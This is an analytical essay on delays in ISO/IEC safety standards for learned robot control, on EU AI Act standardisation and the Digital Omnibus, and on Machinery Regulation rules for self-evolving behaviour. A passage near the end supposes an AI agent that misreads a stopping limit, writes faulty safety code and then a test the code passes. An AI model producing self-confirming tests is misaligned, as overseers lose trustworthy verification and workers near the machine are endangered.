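| ISO 10218-1 (previous edition 2011) | June 2017 | Enquiry in 2020, final vote from October 2024 | February 2025 |
| IEC 61508, third edition (previous edition 2010) | By 2022 | Enquiry from February to May 2025, final vote closed in November 2026 | Expected in early 2027 |
| TR 5469 | By November 2022 | Final vote in autumn 2023 | January 2024 |
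| TS 22440 | May 2024 (Part 1) | Comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026 | Not yet |

TR 5469 should have been the easiest of these to finish, because a Technical Report contains no requirements and needs only a simple majority. Its project record shows it was due on 9 June 2023, but it came out seven months later, on 8 January 2024. Thirty-one months ago, ISO/IEC registered Part 1 of TS 22440. The final vote on the new edition of IEC 61508 Part 1 closed more than 16 years after the previous edition came out (IEC, 2026).

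The two formal votes on ISO 10218-1, the enquiry and the final vote, lasted 12 and 8 weeks, or about 5% of the roughly 400 weeks between the start of work and publication. About four years passed between the two votes, the period in which a committee deals with comments and revises the text.

### What AI could do in the meantime

Two days before ISO began work on the new ISO 10218-1, researchers at Google posted "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. By the time ISO finished the standard, companies were already using transformers to control robot arms.

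METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, has a measure of AI progress that can be compared with these dates. It times skilled people on a range of software tasks, then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which an AI agent succeeds half the time.

| Date | What the committees were doing | Task length for the best AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | SC 42 was revising TR 5469 | About 5 minutes |
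| February 2025 | ISO published ISO 10218-1, and IEC opened the enquiry on IEC 61508 | About 1 hour |
| November 2025 | The joint group was drafting TS 22440 | About 5 hours |

METR found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, so the delay to TR 5469 alone was long enough for about one doubling. The last two rows imply a doubling time of about four months, and agents have improved a good deal since.

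One useful measure of learned robot control is how often a robot succeeds in situations that were not in its training data. In July 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its RT-2 model succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1, which Google had announced the previous December. Both models turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements. The rate therefore nearly doubled between the November 2022 and September 2023 drafts of TR 5469.

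The comparison shows that a committee can't assume the components on the market at publication will resemble those it discussed at the start. Neither measure shows that a safety requirement is out of date. An agent's programming skill has no direct connection with how often a camera system misses a kneeling worker, and the worker's walking speed hasn't changed since 2017.

One example in TR 5469 suggests that committee documents can be out of date for reasons other than slow drafting. SC 42's list of software frameworks for machine learning includes Theano, an early one from the University of Montreal. Theano's developers announced in September 2017 that they would stop major development, more than six years before the report came out. ISO and IEC set up SC 42 shortly after that announcement, so Theano was already a poor example when the committee began. Faster drafting would not have prevented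 this mistake, but a quick check of each named product before the final vote would have. The mistake is harmless, since nobody has to use Theano.

### When the law waits for a standard

EU product laws usually state requirements in general terms and leave the technical detail to standards. For example, the AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but doesn't specify how many people a detector may miss. High-risk systems include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and AI that serves as a safety component in a product that needs an independent assessment.

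Developers who follow a harmonised standard get a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that their system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. Developers may use another method, but then they have to show that the system meets those requirements themselves. A large company can pay for that work, but a small maker of camera systems may have to wait for the standard.

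The presumption applies to a published standard only once the European Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law, and lists it if it does.

The European Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, before the AI Act was law, with a deadline of April 2025. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, missed that deadline, and the Commission then updated its request. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new deadline as August 2025, while slides from the Council of the EU give August 2026. Most of the standards missed both dates.

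In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, which they described as exceptional and temporary. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), JTC 21 would set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups could make final comments on each draft before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, JTC 21 could skip the formal vote and leave the remaining comments for the next version of the standard. The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

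One of them, EN 18286, now exists. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to develop and maintain its AI systems. It entered the enquiry on 30 October 2025, seven weeks after its due date, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*. Its formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to its later project record, so JTC 21 apparently did not use the shortcut of skipping that vote. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July.

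EN 18286 supports the AI Act's article on quality management. A company that makes person detectors could have excellent procedures for recording decisions and approving changes, and still sell a detector that misses too many people. The standards on subjects closer to the detector's performance are still to come.

The legal status of EN 18286 is also less clear than the announcement suggests. The European Parliament's briefing dates the standard's publication to October. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July and it entered into force on 14 October. The October date may refer to the listing in the Official Journal or to another formal step. Only the listing would give companies the presumption of conformity.

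JTC 21 will probably miss the boards' target for at least one other standard. Its draft on AI cybersecurity went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* gives a publication date of January 2027. If the draft took nine months from enquiry to publication, as EN 18286 did, it would come out in early February.

### How the EU moved the dates

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems, originally set for 2 August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before they were due to apply.

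| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have their own safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU mentions late standards twice in the recitals, which explain the reasons for a law. Slow progress in setting up national authorities was another reason for the delay, so JTC 21 was not solely responsible.

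When the Commission proposed the change in November 2025, it wanted the obligations to start a fixed time after it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than the dates in the table. Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates for everybody. This gives companies certainty and prevents a committee from postponing the law by failing to finish a standard. But if the standards are late again, lawmakers will again have to choose in 2027 between enforcing requirements without the promised technical detail and changing the dates a second time.

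Critics on opposite sides think the Omnibus left the underlying problem unsolved. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU "only bought (itself) more time". Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European trade union confederation ETUC in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), fear that workers will lose protection and object mainly to the Omnibus's changes for machinery.

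### "Self-evolving behaviour" in the Machinery Regulation

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and has stricter requirements on AI-enabled functions than the old rules, according to RISE's *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*. The regulation's AI requirements mostly concern "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

Before selling a machine, a manufacturer must consider any hazards that could foreseeably arise as its behaviour evolves. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data available for a year.

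If a safety component has self-evolving behaviour that uses machine learning, an independent body has to assess it. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so manufacturers could take it to mean either a component that keeps learning after release or any component whose behaviour came from training, even if its weights are now frozen.

Under the broad reading, the camera system that stops the robot arm always needs an independent assessment. Under the narrow reading, it counts as an ordinary device for detecting people, which the manufacturer can assess alone if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. For now, both readings probably lead to an independent assessment, because no harmonised standard deals properly with learned detectors. Once JTC 21 or another committee writes one, manufacturers will have a strong reason to prefer the narrow reading.

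The Regulation's condition about a "defined task and movement space" is easier to apply. For an arm with a learned planner, an integrator can enforce the movement space with the conventional limiting functions in ISO 10218. The task is harder to define if the arm follows spoken instructions.

### How the AI Act now treats machinery

Before the Omnibus, an AI safety component in a machine would have had to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements as well as the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, which lists products to which the high-risk requirements don't apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts (detailed rules it adopts under powers from the legislature). These must apply by 2 August 2028 and give protection consistent with the AI Act. *Machinery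 Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, says that manufacturers should in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two.

As of December 2026, the position for a manufacturer of the camera system is therefore as follows:

- The Machinery Regulation, with its requirements on self-evolving behaviour, applies in about six weeks.
- The AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems will not apply to the machine directly.
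- Equivalent requirements should apply through the Machinery Regulation by August 2028, but the Commission has not yet settled their wording.
- Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, the manufacturer can use those under the AI Act to claim a presumption of conformity.

The last of these helps less than it seems to. Only one of the AI Act standards has been published, and the presumption covers the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI, most of which the Commission has yet to write. Ståhl and Romani similarly write that standards "cannot create a protection that the legislation itself does not guarantee".

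Critics of the Omnibus argue that it leaves a two-year gap in which machinery has no equivalent of the AI Act's obligations, such as those on data governance and quality management. They illustrate the danger with a forklift that has AI emergency braking. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise the person, and the driver has to brake. Afterwards nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault, because there is no record.

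The gap is smaller than this suggests. The AI Act's requirements for such products were not yet in force, and they have been postponed to August 2028 for other products too. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get the new requirements at the same time as products such as lifts. The Machinery Regulation's recording requirement should also give investigators some of the evidence missing from the forklift story, though a log of decisions might not reveal a fault in the training data. The larger risk is that the Commission misses its deadline, in which case lifts would have binding requirements for high-risk AI from August 2028 while machinery would have only the general ones.

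The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component, which now covers any component whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The recitals exclude AI that serves only to improve performance or convenience. A person detector clearly qualifies. A manufacturer could argue that a learned motion planner only improves performance, especially if a conventional scanner stops the arm. An inspector might reply that a planner's failure can still endanger a worker, for instance if the arm drops a door. This resembles the dispute over usage levels C and D in TR 5469, but here the answer affects which law applies.

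### The committees' defence

Committees can defend their pace by pointing out that a good requirement does not depend on the technology. In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, IEC described the standard as conceived "with a rapidly developing technology in mind".

Safety standards can remain useful as AI changes if they limit what a system does without prescribing how it works. The limits on dangerous failures per hour make as much sense for a camera system as for the relays of 2010, even if they are hard to test. ISO's formula for the distance between a person and a robot arm works for any planner, including types that nobody had invented when the committee started work. If ISO had written detailed rules for learned motion in 2017, it would probably have based them on methods that robot makers have since abandoned.

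Committees have a much worse record with lists of techniques. IEC's 2010 advice against AI for fault correction relied on references from the 1980s, and engineers had to work around it for more than a decade. This suggests that committees should put lasting requirements in their main standards and advice on methods in documents they can replace quickly. IEC has split the material roughly this way between IEC 61508 and TS 22440.

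SC 42 avoided tying the AI technology classes in TR 5469 to particular algorithms. But the classification still depends on some assumptions about how people build and use AI, and several of these are becoming less reliable.

One requirement is that a model bearing on safety stays fixed after release. This seems clear when learning means changing the weights, but a model's behavior can also change while its weights stay the same. Suppose a factory uses a language model to plan a robot arm's work, and the model keeps notes on each shift and reads them before the next. By December, the notes may lead it to plan quite differently from how it did when engineers tested it in June. A clause that freezes only the weights would not prevent this, so a better clause would cover everything stored between runs that can affect the output.

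SC 42 also sorted components by their role, which works best when each component has one task. A single large model could plan the arm's path (level C in TR 5469), look for people (A1) and check whether a lens is dirty (A2). If engineers can't separate those tasks inside the model, they must treat the whole model as A1, and its size and range of uses make Class III likely. Splitting the work among smaller models would make classification easier but lose the main advantage of using one model.

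A general model makes the hazard analysis harder too. For an arm that only moves car doors, engineers can list what might go wrong. If workers can ask the arm to fetch any tool, the list changes with each request. A worker might ask for an open tin of solvent, which the original analysis did not cover. The scanner would still stop the arm, but a sudden stop could spill the solvent.

Another assumption is that developers can examine the training data. The "three-stage realization principle" in TR 5469 starts with acquiring data, and many of the suggested checks concern how developers chose and labelled that data. A robot maker that adapts a general model from another company may know what data it added but almost nothing about the rest. It can test the finished robot, but it can't produce much of the evidence about training.

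Development tools raise a similar problem, because an AI agent may now write safety software and test it in one session. If the agent wrongly takes the arm's 80-millisecond stopping limit to apply only at low speed, it can write faulty code and then a test that the code passes. IEC's rules on independent verification were meant for people and departments, so assessors will have to decide whether a second session with the same model counts as independent. It probably shouldn't, because it is likely to misread requirements in the same way as the first.

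The defence is therefore strongest where a conventional device makes the learned component's behaviour almost irrelevant to safety. If safety depends on the learned component itself, a requirement on the function still sets the right goal, but committees must also specify what evidence is sufficient, and that advice soon goes out of date.

### Faster ways to publish

Committees and governments have several quicker options, which differ in who gets to check the text.

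| Route | Time saved | Scrutiny lost |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | No enquiry among all national bodies | Countries outside the committee have no vote |
| Technical Specification | The committee can publish before it has full consensus | Opposition of between a quarter and a third can no longer block the text |
| Workshop agreement | Often finished within about a year | Only the participants approve it, so national bodies have no vote |
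| Amendment | The committee discusses only the parts it wants to change | Little for the new text, but nobody has to re-examine the rest |
| Company rules | Days or weeks | No outsider has to see them |
| Government rules | The government sets the timetable | Committee experts and national bodies lose their control over the text |

A PAS can give an industry something to use while opinions are still forming, as PAS 8800 did for cars. The text may soon change, which is acceptable if users know that the document is provisional, but less so if a carmaker signs a ten-year supply contract that refers to the first version.

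ISO/TS 15066 gave factories requirements for shared workspaces about nine years before ISO moved most of them into ISO 10218, which shows how useful a Technical Specification can be. But the lower voting threshold for Technical Specifications doesn't make their requirements easier to write. ISO/IEC closed comments on the committee draft of TS 22440 Part 3 almost two years after registering Part 1, and the main vote was still to come.

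Interested companies and other participants negotiate the text of a workshop agreement directly. This could suit a narrow technical question, such as a common format for recording what a person detector registered before a stop. It would be a poor way to decide how many people the detector is allowed to miss, because the participants could easily include more firms that sell detectors than people who work beside the detectors.

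Amendments are the least risky option, but they can repair a standard only if its general approach still works. CENELEC's railway amendment should take only about a year from draft to publication, partly because it adds no technical requirements.

Company rules can change as fast as the product. A robot maker that discovers its detector misses people in rain capes can stop shipments the same afternoon, whereas a committee might need years to add rain capes to a list of test conditions. But the company can relax its rules just as quickly if a competitor is about to launch. Customers can reduce this risk by writing the rules into their contracts or asking an outside assessor to check them.

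Governments can write technical requirements themselves. In the EU these are called common specifications, and they can give a presumption of conformity, as harmonised standards do. The AI Act allows the Commission to adopt them when a standard it requested is late, but the recitals to the Omnibus say that common specifications were delayed too. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade board, Kommerskollegium, says that copyright questions remain unresolved, and that extending common specifications to more laws before the EU reforms its standards system could cause fragmentation and uncertainty.

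In October 2026, the European Commission proposed a reform that aims to cut the average time for developing a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission would set clearer deadlines, accept interim documents to help show conformity, and let other organisations write standards when a need is urgent or highly specialised. The proposal would also strengthen the duty to involve small firms, civil society and public authorities, and make standards under EU law free to read. Parliament and the Council still have to examine it. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three groups that represent small businesses welcomed the proposal's aims on 3 December but called for stronger representation.

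Even a standard written in four years would be slow compared with AI. If the length of task that agents can finish doubles every seven months, it grows more than 100-fold in four years and more than 1,000-fold in six. No realistic committee procedure could keep up with that, so choosing the right things to standardise matters more than cutting the process from six years to four.

Speed and scrutiny are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. Votes take up so little of the process that a committee can save years only by spending less time on comments, which let outsiders point out what the experts have missed. JTC 21 therefore gave up more by deferring comments than by omitting the vote. If a safety representative's comment about kneeling workers has to wait for the next version, manufacturers could spend several years testing only with people who are standing.

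A committee could avoid this by sorting the comments before it defers any. Before publication, it would settle the comments that describe how somebody could get hurt, so the first edition would cover the kneeling worker. It would leave requests for clearer wording, extra examples or better alignment with other standards until later. Somebody would have to decide which comments are urgent, and companies might label commercial objections as safety concerns.
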